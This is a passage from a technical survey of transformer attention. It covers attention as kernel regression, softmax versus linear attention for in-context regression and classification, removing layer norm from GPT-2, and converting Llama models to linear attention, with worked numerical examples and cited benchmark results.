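$$\exp(\beta\, q^\top k_i) = e^{\beta\lVert q\rVert^2/2}\; e^{\beta\lVert k_i\rVert^2/2}\; e^{-\beta\lVert q-k_i\rVert^2/2}.$$

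The first factor is the same for every key, so it cancels in the ratio. The second cancels for all queries only if all keys have the same length. In that case attention is exactly Gaussian kernel regression with $h = 1/\sqrt\beta$, or about 2.8 for 64-dimensional keys. *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation* (2022) gives normalised keys as the condition. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) also normalises the query, which is unnecessary because the first factor cancels anyway.

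If the keys differ in length, the second factor favours the longer ones. For the query $(0,1)$ in the two-token example, a Gaussian kernel with $h=1$ gives weights of 0.38 and 0.62 and an output of 4.24, while the softmax gives weights of 0.27 and 0.73 and an output of 4.46. For the query $(1,0)$, which equals the first key, the Gaussian kernel gives that key a weight of 0.62, but the softmax weights both keys equally. This equal weighting also prevents the Hopfield network from storing $(1,0)$.

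Layer norm doesn't generally make the keys equal in length. RMSNorm gives all token vectors the same length before the key projection, but $W_K$ can stretch some directions more than others. One solution is to append $-\tfrac12\lVert k\rVert^2$ to every key and a 1 to every query, which cancels the unwanted factor that depends on key length. A linear projection can't compute a squared length, so an earlier nonlinear step has to do it. *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (2023) uses a nonlinear embedding to prove that softmax attention can represent a Gaussian smoother exactly.

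### Asymmetric kernels

A distance-based kernel has the same value when its two inputs are swapped. Attention compares tokens $a$ and $b$ using $\exp(\beta\, a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, b)$, which usually changes when they are swapped. Suppose the query projection reads only the first entry of a token and the key projection only the second. With $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,1)$, the score is 1 when $a$ is the query and 0 when $b$ is. This asymmetry is useful for language, where a current "K" may need to attend to an earlier "Israel" without the reverse being true.

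Tsai and colleagues note in a footnote that a kernel in the strict sense must be symmetric and positive semidefinite, which the attention kernel generally isn't. In *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines*, Wright and Gonzalez (2021) therefore use a more general theory, with one function space for queries and another for keys. They also prove that if large enough two-layer networks compute the queries and keys, the scores can approximate any continuous function of two tokens on a bounded domain, so we learn little about what attention computes by calling it a kernel method in this broad sense.

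The choice between these kernels made little difference to performance. When Tsai and colleagues trained models to translate German into English, the Gaussian kernel scored 34.3 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, against 34.0 for the usual exponential. Forcing $W_Q = W_K$ lowered either score by at most 0.2. On the WikiText-103 language-modelling benchmark, all four combinations of kernel and weights (tied or untied) had a perplexity between 24.0 and 24.2, although those models kept a separate position term that was asymmetric. Wright and Gonzalez also found similar translation scores for the two kernels. But both groups trained each model with its own kernel from the start, so the results don't imply that a head trained with the usual softmax acts like a Gaussian smoother.

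### Which guarantees survive in a single head

The Hopfield convergence theorem assumes that the output becomes the next state while the patterns stay fixed. A single head applied once doesn't meet that condition, and neither does a stack of self-attention layers, because every layer changes the tokens that supply the keys. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Transformers* (2022) makes this objection and finds a closer match in translation models, where the decoder attends to a separate set of vectors produced by the encoder.

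Repeatedly updating all tokens at once can have a very different outcome. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024) studies a toy model whose only parameter is $\beta$. Earlier work on this model had conjectured that the tokens quickly gather into a few clusters, stay there for a very long time and eventually merge into one. The system would still converge, but it would lose the differences between the patterns it was meant to store.

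Any softmax head can do something similar to one-step retrieval, whatever its values. If one token's score exceeds the other 999 scores by at least 10, that token receives more than 95% of the attention, and the output is close to its value. This doesn't require an energy function or keys of equal length. But we can't use the capacity theorem to determine whether a trained head has such gaps between its scores, because the theorem assumes random patterns of equal length, and a trained head's keys don't fit that assumption.

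The main classical guarantee for kernel regression is consistency, which means that the prediction approaches the true average value at $q$ as the number of observations grows. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) credits a proof to Mack and Silverman (1982). The bandwidth has to shrink as the data grow, but slowly enough that the number of observations within it keeps increasing. In a standard transformer, $\beta$ and the projections don't change with the length of the prompt, so a longer prompt can reduce random error, but the bias from the fixed bandwidth remains.

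Suppose the keys are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, and each value equals its key. The correct prediction for a query $q$ is $q$. With $\beta = 1$ and unlimited examples, Gaussian regression predicts $0.8q$ and softmax attention predicts $4q$. Increasing $\beta$ brings the Gaussian prediction closer to $q$, as the classical theory requires. The softmax prediction is $4\beta q$, so it moves further from $q$ as $\beta$ increases, because the head gives more weight to the keys farthest from zero on the query's side than to the keys nearest the query.

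Training can compensate for this. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that kernel regression measures similarity only by the distance between inputs, whereas attention learns its similarity measure from the responses. In the example, learned projections that divide the scores by 4 make the softmax prediction exactly right. But if the key variance were 1, a head with the same weights would predict $q/4$, however many examples the prompt contained.

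## What happens to the linear-attention results when the softmax returns?

The gradient-descent construction needs attention weights that grow with the scores, but softmax weights always sum to one. How much of the linear theory still holds with a softmax depends on the number of heads, the size of the scores and the distribution of the tokens in the prompt.

### Why one head can't answer 6

For the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and the query 3, the gradient step with a rate of 0.4 predicts 6. Suppose a softmax head computes the scores $\beta x_i x_q$ and averages the labels. The second example gets the weight $1/(1+e^{-3\beta})$, so the head's answer is

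$$\hat y = 2 + \frac{2}{1+e^{-3\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is 3.9. As $\beta$ grows it approaches 4, and for very negative $\beta$ it approaches 2. The answer stays between 2 and 4 for every $\beta$, because an average of the labels can't fall outside their range.

Multiplying the output by a constant doesn't solve the problem. A factor of 1.54 raises 3.9 to 6, but the same head outputs 3.2 for the query $-3$, where the line $y = 2x$ gives $-6$. Both labels are positive, so a head with a positive factor has a positive output for every query.

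### Two heads of opposite sign

A second head with a negative output weight removes this restriction. Let one head use $\beta$ and the other $-\beta$, and multiply their difference by $\mu$. For a query $x_q$, the two heads together output

$$\hat y = 2\mu\tanh(\beta x_q/2) \approx \mu\beta\, x_q.$$

The approximation is good when the scores are small. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\mu = 20$, the queries 3 and $-3$ give 5.96 and $-5.96$. The query 30 gives 36 instead of 60, because its scores are no longer small. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.01 and raising $\mu$ to 200 brings the result for 30 to 59.6.

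Von Oswald and colleagues had already seen a second head greatly reduce the gap to gradient descent. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, worked out which predictor such heads learn. For $L$ examples and small scores $\gamma x_i^\top x_q$, the softmax weights are approximately

$$\frac1L\Big(1 + \gamma\,(x_i - \bar x)^\top x_q\Big),$$

where $\bar x$ is the average input in the prompt. Subtracting the negative head cancels the constant, which leaves

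$$\hat y \approx \frac{2\mu\gamma}{L}\sum_{i=1}^L y_i\,(x_i-\bar x)^\top x_q.$$

This is one gradient step from zero on inputs with their mean subtracted, which He and colleagues call debiased gradient descent. The mean appears because the softmax divides by the sum of its exponentials. Centring matters a lot in the two-pair example, where the mean input is 1.5 and a centred step with the old rate of 0.4 would predict only 0.6. The prediction above is 6 because the rate there is $2\mu\beta = 4$, ten times as large. With 40 inputs drawn around zero, centring changes little.

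He et al. trained one-layer softmax models from random weights on five-dimensional Gaussian inputs, with 40 examples per prompt and label noise of variance 0.1. In every head, the score became $\omega$ times $x_i^\top x_q$, and the output became $\mu$ times the averaged labels. The two-head model learned $\omega \approx \pm 0.13$ and $\mu \approx \pm 3.5$. The single-head model learned $\mu \approx 1.42$ and $\omega \approx 0.52$, which made its scores about four times as large. A four-head model learned the same predictor as the two-head model. Two of its heads together replaced the two-head model's negative head, and another contributed nothing.

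The single head had a higher error. He and colleagues' approximation of the training loss indicates by how much. If the best output scale is used, the loss for noise variance $\nu$ and $d$-dimensional inputs is

$$1 + \nu - \frac{1}{1 + c\,(1+\nu)\,d/L},$$

where $c$ approaches 1 for two heads as their scores shrink, and is at least $e \approx 2.72$ for one head. In their setting this gives 0.22 for two heads and 0.37 for one, of which 0.1 is unavoidable noise. Both losses approach 0.1 as the prompt gets longer, so the second head is an advantage only for prompts of limited length.

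*Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) describes a different use for several heads. The prompts combine several independent regression tasks, and each head learns to solve one. When there are as many heads as tasks, the best single-head model has a larger error than the multi-head model, by a factor equal to the number of heads. The proof that training converges to this solution requires a special initialisation, and the analysis assumes Gaussian inputs that vary equally in all directions. The heads don't need to be paired with opposite signs here. Each head is a kernel smoother with scores of ordinary size, but it predicts a linear function well because of how the inputs are distributed.

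### Infinitely many Gaussian tokens

Suppose the prompt contains infinitely many independent tokens from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. A softmax head multiplies the density at each point $z'$ by $e^{uz'}$, where $u$ depends on the query, and rescales the result to sum to one. Completing the square in the exponent gives

$$-\frac{(z'-m)^2}{2s^2} + uz' = -\frac{(z'-m-s^2u)^2}{2s^2} + \text{constant}.$$

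The constant cancels in the softmax, leaving a normal distribution with mean $m + s^2u$ and the same variance. Exponential weighting therefore only shifts the mean, in proportion to $u$.

The same calculation works for vectors. Write $V$, $K$ and $Q$ for the value, key and query matrices and $\Gamma$ for the covariance of the tokens. For a query token $z$, $u$ becomes $K^\top Q z$, and the head's output is

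$$Vm + V\Gamma K^\top Q z.$$

Boursier and Boyer (2026) build their analysis in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* on this lemma, which they take from earlier work by Castin and colleagues. The lemma also explains why softmax attention over keys of variance 4 predicted $4q$ in the earlier kernel-regression example.

In the regression task, suppose the prompt contains infinitely many pairs on the line $y = 2x$, with $x$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the score is $x\,x_q$. For the query $x_q = 3$, the softmax weights shift the average of $x$ from 0 to 3, so the weighted average of the labels is 6. One softmax head now gives the right answer at an ordinary temperature. It still computes an average of the labels, but that average can reach 6 because some of the labels are now larger than 6.

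When the tokens have mean zero, softmax attention gives the same output as linear attention with its sum divided by the number of tokens. When the mean is not zero, the outputs differ. For example, if the tokens have mean 1 and variance 1 and all the matrices are 1, softmax attention outputs $1 + 2 = 3$ for the query 2. Linear attention multiplies the query by the mean square of the tokens, which is 2, and outputs 4.

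The linear formula also requires Gaussian tokens. If the tokens are $+1$ and $-1$ with equal probability, the average over infinitely many of them is $\tanh(u)$, which never exceeds 1. In general, the average is the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}\,e^{u^\top z'}$ with respect to $u$. This gradient is linear in $u$ (up to a constant) for every $u$ only if the logarithm is quadratic, which happens only for Gaussian distributions. For other distributions with light enough tails, the linear formula is a first-order approximation for small $u$.

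### How long the prompt has to be

Boursier and Boyer bound the difference between a prompt of $L$ tokens and the infinite limit. They assume independent tokens from a distribution with mean zero that is sub-Gaussian, which means that its tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. Let $T_L$ and $T_\infty$ be the two outputs and $\sigma \ge 1$ the scale of the tokens' tails. Averaged over prompts and over a fresh query with tails of scale 1,

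$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert T_L - T_\infty\rVert^2 \le c_1\sigma^6\,\frac{\ln L}{L^{c_2/\sigma^2}}.$$

The constants depend on the dimension and the weights. The gradients with respect to the weights satisfy a similar bound under an extra condition on moments. The tokens don't have to be Gaussian, but if they aren't, the limit $T_\infty$ isn't linear.

The bound proves convergence but is far too loose to use for choosing a prompt length. In the explicit version, one term scales as $\ln L / L^{1/(192\sigma^2\lVert K^\top Q\rVert^2)}$. If $\sigma$ and the norm of $K^\top Q$ are both 1, this term grows until $L$ reaches $e^{192}$, or about $10^{83}$ tokens, and only then starts to decrease.

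Actual convergence can be much faster. Boursier and Boyer reused He and colleagues' regression task with prompts of up to 1,000 examples. As the prompt grew, the outputs and gradients of softmax and linear attention at the same random initial weights became steadily more alike, and their weights followed steadily more similar paths in training. However, random initial weights usually give small attention scores, which makes it easier for the two kinds of attention to agree.

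After training, linear attention had a lower error than softmax attention at every length Boursier and Boyer tested, and the gap narrowed for longer prompts. He et al. report the opposite ranking, but they trained at 40 examples and evaluated at other lengths, where linear attention fails because its sum grows with the number of examples. Boursier and Boyer avoided this problem by dividing the sum by $L$ and training each model at the length they tested. Softmax attention doesn't need the division because duplicating every pair halves each weight and leaves the output unchanged.

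Large scores make convergence slow. For standard normal tokens in one dimension and a query that gives a token $z'$ the score $4z'$, the limit is 4. Half of the total weight in that limit comes from tokens above 4, but only about one token in 30,000 is that large. The output is a weighted average of the tokens, so it can't exceed the largest one, which is typically about 3.2 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

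The number of tokens needed to estimate the softmax denominator grows quickly with the slope $a$. Over $L$ tokens, the variance of the average of $e^{az'}$, relative to its squared mean, is $(e^{a^2}-1)/L$. A standard error of 10% therefore requires about 170 tokens at a slope of 1 and about 890 million at a slope of 4.

*Token Sample Complexity of Attention* (Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues, 2025) summarises this effect in one number, the attention horizon $H = \lVert\Sigma^{1/2}K^\top Q\,\Sigma^{1/2}\rVert$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the tokens. $H$ is large when attention emphasises directions in which the tokens vary a lot. For Gaussian tokens, the paper predicts that the error of the output averaged over the prompt's $n$ tokens falls as $n^{-1/(2(1+H^2))}$, and simulations in four dimensions agreed over a wide range of $H$. Halving the error takes 4 times as many tokens at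 $H = 0$ (the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate), 16 times as many at $H = 1$, and about 1,000 times as many at $H = 2$. The paper's theorem for general sub-Gaussian tokens has $32H^2$ in place of $H^2$, and whether the Gaussian rate is the best possible is left open.

If the attention scores become so large that each query selects a single token, the error for one-dimensional Gaussian tokens falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. The predicted error drops from about 0.19 standard deviations with 1,000 tokens to 0.13 with a million.

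### Why text need not fit

The theorems assume that tokens are drawn independently, but the words of a text depend on each other and on their order. Many attention heads, such as induction heads, also rely on one particular token. In the limit of an infinitely long prompt, the distribution of tokens replaces the prompt, so a word that occurs once has no effect.

Normalisation keeps the token vectors bounded and therefore sub-Gaussian, so the convergence bounds can apply to independent draws of them. But bounded tokens are not Gaussian, and their softmax-weighted average can't keep growing in proportion to the query vector's norm, as the linear formula requires. Even if a long prompt brings the output close to its limit, that limit may be far from linear attention.

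Bohbot and colleagues measured convergence on real text in BigBird, a model for long documents, and in BERT. For BigBird they used news articles and Wikipedia text in English, German and Chinese, extended the model's context to as many as 500,000 tokens, and sampled smaller sets of tokens from it. The error fell more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, and more slowly still where $H$ was larger. They sampled the tokens independently, which removes much of the dependence found in ordinary prompts, but sampling from windows around each query also gave slow rates. They measured the error against softmax attention over the whole text, so these results describe the speed of convergence and don't test whether the limit is linear.

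The model's predictions stayed fairly accurate despite the slow convergence. When classifying scientific papers into 11 categories, BigBird was 86.4% accurate with all keys and 84.5% accurate when each query attended to a random quarter of them. Using half the keys instead of a quarter raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

### Classification, where the softmax does better

The tasks so far were linear, so a layer limited to a linear gradient step lost little. In *Softmax ≥ Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) used a classification task with curved boundaries. For each prompt, they drew five prototype vectors at random on the unit sphere and gave every point the class of its nearest prototype. The prompt contained 20 labelled points from each class and an unlabelled query, in 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions. The models had one attention head, no MLP block and no layer norm, and were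 trained on cross-entropy, the loss that language models use.

Linear attention can perform an exact gradient step on this loss, starting from zero weights. Zero weights give every class the same probability, so the error for each example is a constant minus its label vector. The constant cancels in the final softmax over classes.

If a kernel $k$ replaces the dot product, the same derivation gives a step of kernel gradient descent, which fits a function in the kernel's feature space. The score (logit) for each class is then the sum of $k(x_i, x_q)$ over the examples of that class, times a learning rate. With a Gaussian kernel and inputs of length one, softmax attention differs from this only by its denominator. Writing $y_i$ for the vector that marks the class of example $i$, the logits are

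$$c\,\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\frac{e^{x_i^\top x_q/h^2}}{\sum_j e^{x_j^\top x_q/h^2}},$$

where $h$ is the kernel width and $c$ a constant. Dragutinović and colleagues treat the denominator as part of a "context-adaptive learning rate", which is smaller when many examples lie close to the query.

That rate depends on the query, so one gradient step with a fixed rate can't give the predictions for all queries. The formula is also a kernel smoother applied to the class labels and multiplied by $c$, a description that doesn't involve gradients. The experiments therefore support the formula, but they can't show that gradient descent describes it better than kernel smoothing does.

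To test the formula, Dragutinović and colleagues chose $c$ and $h$ by a grid search for the lowest loss, without fitting them to the trained model. In five dimensions, the trained softmax layer and the formula had almost equal losses and class probabilities on 512 test prompts. In ten dimensions, the two differed slightly, possibly because training had not finished. In some runs, the layer instead learned to attend to the most distant examples and rule out their classes, as a single head with a negative sign would.

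A small example shows why linear attention has trouble with this task. Suppose class A has one example exactly at the query and two at right angles to it, while class B has three examples at 30° from the query. Linear attention gives A a score of 1 and B a score of $3\cos 30° = 2.6$, so it predicts B. With $1/h^2 = 20$, the softmax puts 83% of its weight on the example at the query and predicts A. In the trained models too, linear attention did worst on classes that occupied small, crowded regions.

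Two further models separated the effects of the kernel width and the denominator. Kernel gradient descent with the best width and one fixed rate essentially matched the full softmax model's accuracy but had a higher loss, because a single rate can't adjust the model's confidence from prompt to prompt. A softmax layer with width fixed at $h = 1$ gained little from the adaptive rate. In this task, the learned width accounts for most of the advantage in accuracy, and the denominator mainly improves the confidence of the predictions.

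Dragutinović and colleagues also restored the MLP block in one experiment, with three-dimensional inputs and 30 examples per prompt. This time they reused a limited number of prototype sets during training, so the model could memorise them. With 16 sets, the model first learned to classify from the prompt, and its attention weights resembled the kernel construction. Later it relied more on memorised answers, its accuracy on new sets fell, and its attention weights no longer resembled the construction. With 512 or more sets, learning from the prompt persisted much longer.

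### Which linear results carry over

The results about training carry over best. Boursier and Boyer prove that if the infinite-prompt model's weights stay bounded during training, a softmax layer trained on long enough prompts ends with a risk (average error) at most slightly above the infinite-prompt model's. For noiseless linear regression with Gaussian inputs, they combine this with Ruiqi Zhang, Frei and Bartlett's convergence proof for linear attention to show that one softmax head, started from small weights of a special form, gets as close to zero error as desired when prompts are long enough. Unlike Chen and colleagues' proof, this one allows inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. It gives no formula for the required prompt length and doesn't show that the weights converge at any fixed length.

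With softmax, the claim that attention takes a gradient step holds only in a weaker form for regression with prompts of ordinary length. Two or more heads approximate a centred gradient step as long as their attention scores stay small. A single trained head is a kernel smoother and has a higher error.

Mahankali and colleagues showed that the best linear-attention layer still fits a linear model when the targets are nonlinear. That result doesn't carry over to softmax attention. By adjusting the width of its kernel, a single softmax head can learn the curved class boundaries that a linear layer misses.

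## How much does a trained language model lose when a part is removed or made linear?

The softmax made a clear difference in small models trained on regression and classification. To measure how much the softmax, layer norm and the MLP blocks matter in a language model, researchers have altered trained models one part at a time and compared loss or test scores before and after.

Researchers test this in two ways. They can replace a part and leave all the other weights unchanged, which tests whether those weights depend on the part. They can also train the altered model further so that the other weights adjust. If it then performs as well as the original, further training can turn the original into a good model without the part, though the original may still have used it.

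The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the actual next token. A rise of 0.03 means the geometric mean of these probabilities is about 3% lower.

### Removing layer norm from GPT-2

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the standard deviation $\sigma$, by which layer norm divides each token's vector, with a constant $\bar\sigma$, its average over a few prompts:

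$$\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma(x)}+\beta \quad\longrightarrow\quad \gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}+\beta.$$

The result is linear and folds into the neighbouring weights, so the layer norm is in effect gone.

Replacing the standard deviation with a constant in every layer norm of GPT-2 small at once made the loss undefined or left it far above 20, and further training didn't fix this. The original model has a loss of about 3.1, and guessing uniformly among the 50,000 tokens would give 10.8. The standard deviation varies little between tokens, except at the first position and at end-of-text markers, where it is much larger. With a constant in its place, the next layer receives far longer vectors at those positions than it did in the original training, which probably explains part of the failure.

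Removing the norms gradually did work. Heimersheim froze them one at a time and trained the model briefly after each change, starting with the norms before the MLP blocks, then those before the queries and keys, those before the values, and finally the one before the unembedding. The first token and the end-of-text markers had a separate constant until near the end of the procedure, which used about 500 million tokens and took two hours on one GPU.

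The best model without norms had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, the dataset used for the extra training. This is lower than the original model's 3.095, but only because extra training on that dataset helps any model. GPT-2 small with its norms intact reached 2.966 after the same amount of training, so removing the norms raised the loss by 0.034. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, it raised the loss by 0.050. Heimersheim estimates that shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters would raise the loss by 0.05. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short passage, fell from 30.0% to 29.5%. Guessing gives 25%, so this test can hardly detect damage in such a small model.

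In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed layer norm from all four sizes of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters. An early version of the method had failed on the larger models, so they added a penalty during training that keeps $\sigma$ similar across tokens. For GPT-2 XL, the loss rose by 0.025 on both OpenWebText and a filtered version of the Pile. For comparison, going from GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 XL, which has about twice as many parameters, lowers the OpenWebText loss by 0.14. For the three smaller models, the loss on the filtered Pile rose by between 0.08 and 0.10, and training for longer didn't close the gap.

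The filter, which excludes sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters, matters for GPT-2 XL. On the unfiltered Pile, the mean loss is 130 without layer norm and 2.4 for the original model, although the medians are 1.09 and 1.01. About 99.9% of the losses without layer norm are below 49, so the rest must average more than 100,000. A model with a final layer norm can't produce such losses, because the norm limits the length of the last vector and therefore the size of the logits. Removing layer norm thus causes failures on a few unfamiliar inputs that don't show up in the average loss on ordinary text.

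### What changed inside the models without layer norm

Researchers often use direct logit attribution to see how much an attention head contributes to a prediction. This method multiplies the head's output by the unembedding matrix while holding the scale of the final layer norm at its recorded value. The head's direct effect is the change in the logits after subtracting its output from the final residual stream and recomputing the scale. In GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues found that the attribution differs from the direct effect by an average of 49% of the direct effect's size. The difference is zero in the model without layer norm.

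The zero error follows from algebra, since the two calculations are identical once the final norm is linear. The 49% error is more informative because it is the error researchers accept when they freeze the norm of an ordinary model. Freezing is therefore a poor approximation for this purpose in the original model. Heimersheim had argued that the practice looks safe because removing the norm reduces performance only slightly, but that small loss occurs in a retrained model.

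Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how a prediction would change if an internal vector took its value from another prompt. Baroni and colleagues tested the method on 480 prompts in which the model has to choose between two names, and found that the estimates were no more accurate without layer norm, which some researchers had blamed for much of the error. The error must come largely from the remaining nonlinearities, presumably the softmax and the MLP blocks.

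The "confidence neurons" did change. These are neurons in the last MLP block that have large output weights but affect all logits almost equally. The final softmax cancels anything added equally to all logits, so such a neuron can affect the probabilities only through layer norm. It lengthens the final vector, which makes layer norm shrink the other entries and leaves the model less confident. For example, suppose the final vector has two entries, where the first decides between two tokens and the second raises both logits equally. If the neuron adds 4 to the second entry, the vector changes from $(3,0)$ to $(3,4)$, and RMSNorm's output changes from $(1.41, 0)$ to $(0.85, 1.13)$. If the difference between the logits is twice the first entry of that output, the favoured token's probability falls from 94% to 85%.

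Baroni and colleagues replaced the inputs of the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their average values, one neuron at a time. This raised the original model's loss each time but didn't change the loss of the model without layer norm. That model was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty, was 2.53 instead of 2.86, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy had grown. The neurons already had less effect in the control model, which had the same extra training but kept its layer norms, so part of the change comes from the training.

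Layer norm also affects the length of the first token's vector. In the original GPT-2 Medium, that vector grows to a length of about 3,600, close to ten times that of the other tokens. Without layer norm, it stays between about 300 and 500. Removing layer norm reduced the share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token only from 55% to 45%. This matches what Sun and colleagues found in Llama and Qwen models.

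Baroni and colleagues conclude that layer norm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". Their results support the narrower claim that a model of GPT-2's size can do without layer norm. The original GPT-2, however, uses layer norm to regulate its confidence and stops working when all its norms are frozen.

### Training linear attention to imitate the softmax

A constant cannot replace the softmax, because the softmax's output depends on how all the scores compare. Linearisation, which replaces a trained model's softmax attention with linear attention, therefore starts by training a substitute for the attention in each layer. Zhang, Arora and colleagues (2025) linearise models in two steps in *LOLCATS*.

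In the first step, every head keeps its queries, keys and values and gets two new feature maps, $\phi_q$ and $\phi_k$. It computes its output with the formula of Katharopoulos and colleagues, including the denominator. Training adjusts only the two maps, to minimize the squared error between the head's output and the softmax output. One design for the maps, Hedgehog, multiplies the query or key by a learned matrix $W$, then applies one softmax to the entries of the result and another to their negatives. With 128 features per token, it can't reproduce the exponential for all queries and keys, but the fit only has to be good on those that occur in text.

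The second step swaps in the new layers and trains the whole model to predict the next token. It adjusts the attention matrices only by adding low-rank corrections (LoRA), which change fewer than 0.1% of the parameters.

Zhang, Arora and colleagues measured the perplexity of Llama 3 8B on held-out instructions and answers from the dataset used for the conversion. Swapping in untrained feature maps gave a perplexity of 2,448. Perplexity was 61 after the first step, which trained the feature maps, and 3.9 after the second, which trained the corrections. Skipping the first step and training the corrections for twice as long gave 9.0.

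The perplexity of 61 is a result of errors accumulating over layers. During the first step, each layer receives its inputs from the original softmax model. Only after the swap do the inputs include errors from the layers below. As a rough illustration, suppose each of 32 layers adds an error of 1%. The total is 5.7% if the errors are independent and 32% if they all point the same way. If each layer also enlarges the errors it receives by a tenth, the total is about 200%. The whole model can therefore be inaccurate even if every layer fits well.

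The errors were also uneven. When all layers shared one training loss, later layers could have 200 times the squared error of earlier ones, and errors were largest where the softmax concentrated its weight on a few tokens. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) reports the same weakness in the basic form of linear attention. Even the best feature maps are still worse at imitating a head that looks up one particular token than one that averages over many.

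### Perplexity against test scores

A perplexity of 3.9 may not show that the converted model works, so the table below gives test scores for Llama 3 8B from Zhang, Arora and colleagues. The first column is the average score on five tests of common sense and school science, with no examples in the prompt. The second is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with five solved questions in the prompt.

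| Attention | Five-test average (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax (original) | 73.1 | 66.6 |
| Linear only | 62.0 | 24.2 |
| Linear plus softmax over the last 64 tokens | 74.2 | 52.8 |

The model with linear attention alone scored 24.2% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing because each question has four options. It lost 11 points on the other tests.

Average loss can hide a large failure on a small share of tokens. Suppose one token in a hundred requires the model to look up something far back in the text, and the model's probability for the correct token falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The loss on those tokens rises by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, but the average loss rises by only 0.022, which is less than the increase from removing layer norm from GPT-2 XL.

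The last row of the table shows the actual LoLCATs method. Each head applies the exponential to the 64 most recent tokens and linear attention to everything earlier, with one common denominator. The average on the five tests is then slightly above the original model's, but MMLU is still 14 points lower. This is probably because the five tests use short questions without examples, so much of the prompt fits inside the 64-token window, while the MMLU prompt includes five solved questions that take up far more than 64 tokens, so most of them are handled by linear attention.

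The window also contributed more than training the feature maps. With the Hedgehog map and no window, the MMLU score was 23.8% with or without the first step. Adding the window alone raised it to 45.8%, and adding both the window and the first step raised it to 52.8%. The high average on the five tests is therefore weak evidence of how well linear attention can replace the softmax.

*Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) makes this point with newer models. It found that just restricting the original softmax attention to a short window, without any training, worked better than LoLCATs-style conversions. Four conversions of Phi-4 models scored between 23.7% and 25.9% on MMLU, although they used more advanced recurrences than plain linear attention. The same conversions scored up to 75.7% on PIQA, a two-option test about everyday physical tasks.

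Larger models lost about as much as smaller ones. With the window, Zhang, Arora and colleagues' conversions of Llama 3.1 lost 11.2 points on MMLU at 8 billion parameters, 11.1 at 70 billion and 10.8 at 405 billion. The first step mattered more as models grew. The 70-billion-parameter model's score fell from 78.8% to 67.7% with that step and to 28.7% without it.

### What the converted models still need

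LoLCATs changes the attention matrices during its second step, so the final scores come from a slightly different model. In *The Key to Going Linear*, Kuzina, Whatmough and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2026) ran a stricter test by freezing all the original weights and training only the parameters of the new attention mechanism. The converted model's performance then depends on how closely the new mechanism can approximate softmax as the original model uses it.

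They compared three mechanisms in Llama and Qwen models: linear attention with feature maps, gated linear attention, in which the old state fades over time, and Gated Delta Networks, which also use the delta rule. The delta rule was consistently the best. In its strongest form, it updates the state by

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\Big(I - \frac{k_tk_t^\top}{\lVert k_t\rVert^2}\Big) + \frac{v_tk_t^\top}{\lVert k_t\rVert^2}.$$

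The matrix in brackets is a projection that removes the state's component along the new key. In the earlier two-token example, with keys $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and values 3 and 5, plain addition gives the state $(8,5)$. Reading it with the two keys returns 8 and 13. The delta rule gives $(4,1)$, which returns 4 and 5, so the second value is exact and the first is off by 1.

Kuzina and colleagues derive a first-order approximation of softmax attention that contains projections of this kind. Gated linear attention can't make this correction because its old state fades at a rate that doesn't depend on the key. The derivation explains the ranking of the mechanisms, but it is only first-order, so it doesn't show that any of them equals softmax attention.

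Even the best mechanism left a gap, which Kuzina and colleagues narrowed by restoring softmax attention for a sliding window of recent tokens and a few "sink tokens", the early tokens on which many heads concentrate their attention. Their converted models also use either short convolutions, which mix neighbouring tokens, or LoRA, which means the original weights no longer stay frozen. With an added cache that holds a fixed number of other tokens, the models matched more complicated methods at retrieving information from long texts. The approach worked for models of up to 32 billion parameters and beat earlier conversions on MMLU.

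The benchmark site Wizwand lists an MMLU score of 63.2% for Kuzina and colleagues' method but doesn't name the model. The scores listed for five other tests are close to those of Llama 3 8B. If the model was Llama 3 8B, the conversion lowered its MMLU score by about 3 points, compared with 14 for LoLCATs.

*STILL* (2026) also keeps a fixed number of tokens under the softmax. Some are the most recent tokens, and the others are tokens that a head selects as important and keeps permanently. All remaining tokens enter the linear state. The memory still has a fixed size, but lookups that need a sharp weight on one token no longer depend on linear attention. Other conversions keep the softmax in whole layers. Zhang, Arora and colleagues report one comparison in which a version of Llama 3 8B converted entirely to Mamba-2 scored 43.2% on MMLU, and one that kept half of its attention layers scored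 56.7%.

The limit comes only partly from the conversion. *Sparse Delta Memory* attributes the weaker long-range recall of linear attention in general to its limited state. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang et al., 2025) recommends that hybrid models use one softmax layer for every three to six linear layers to match a transformer's recall.

### How linear is a whole layer?

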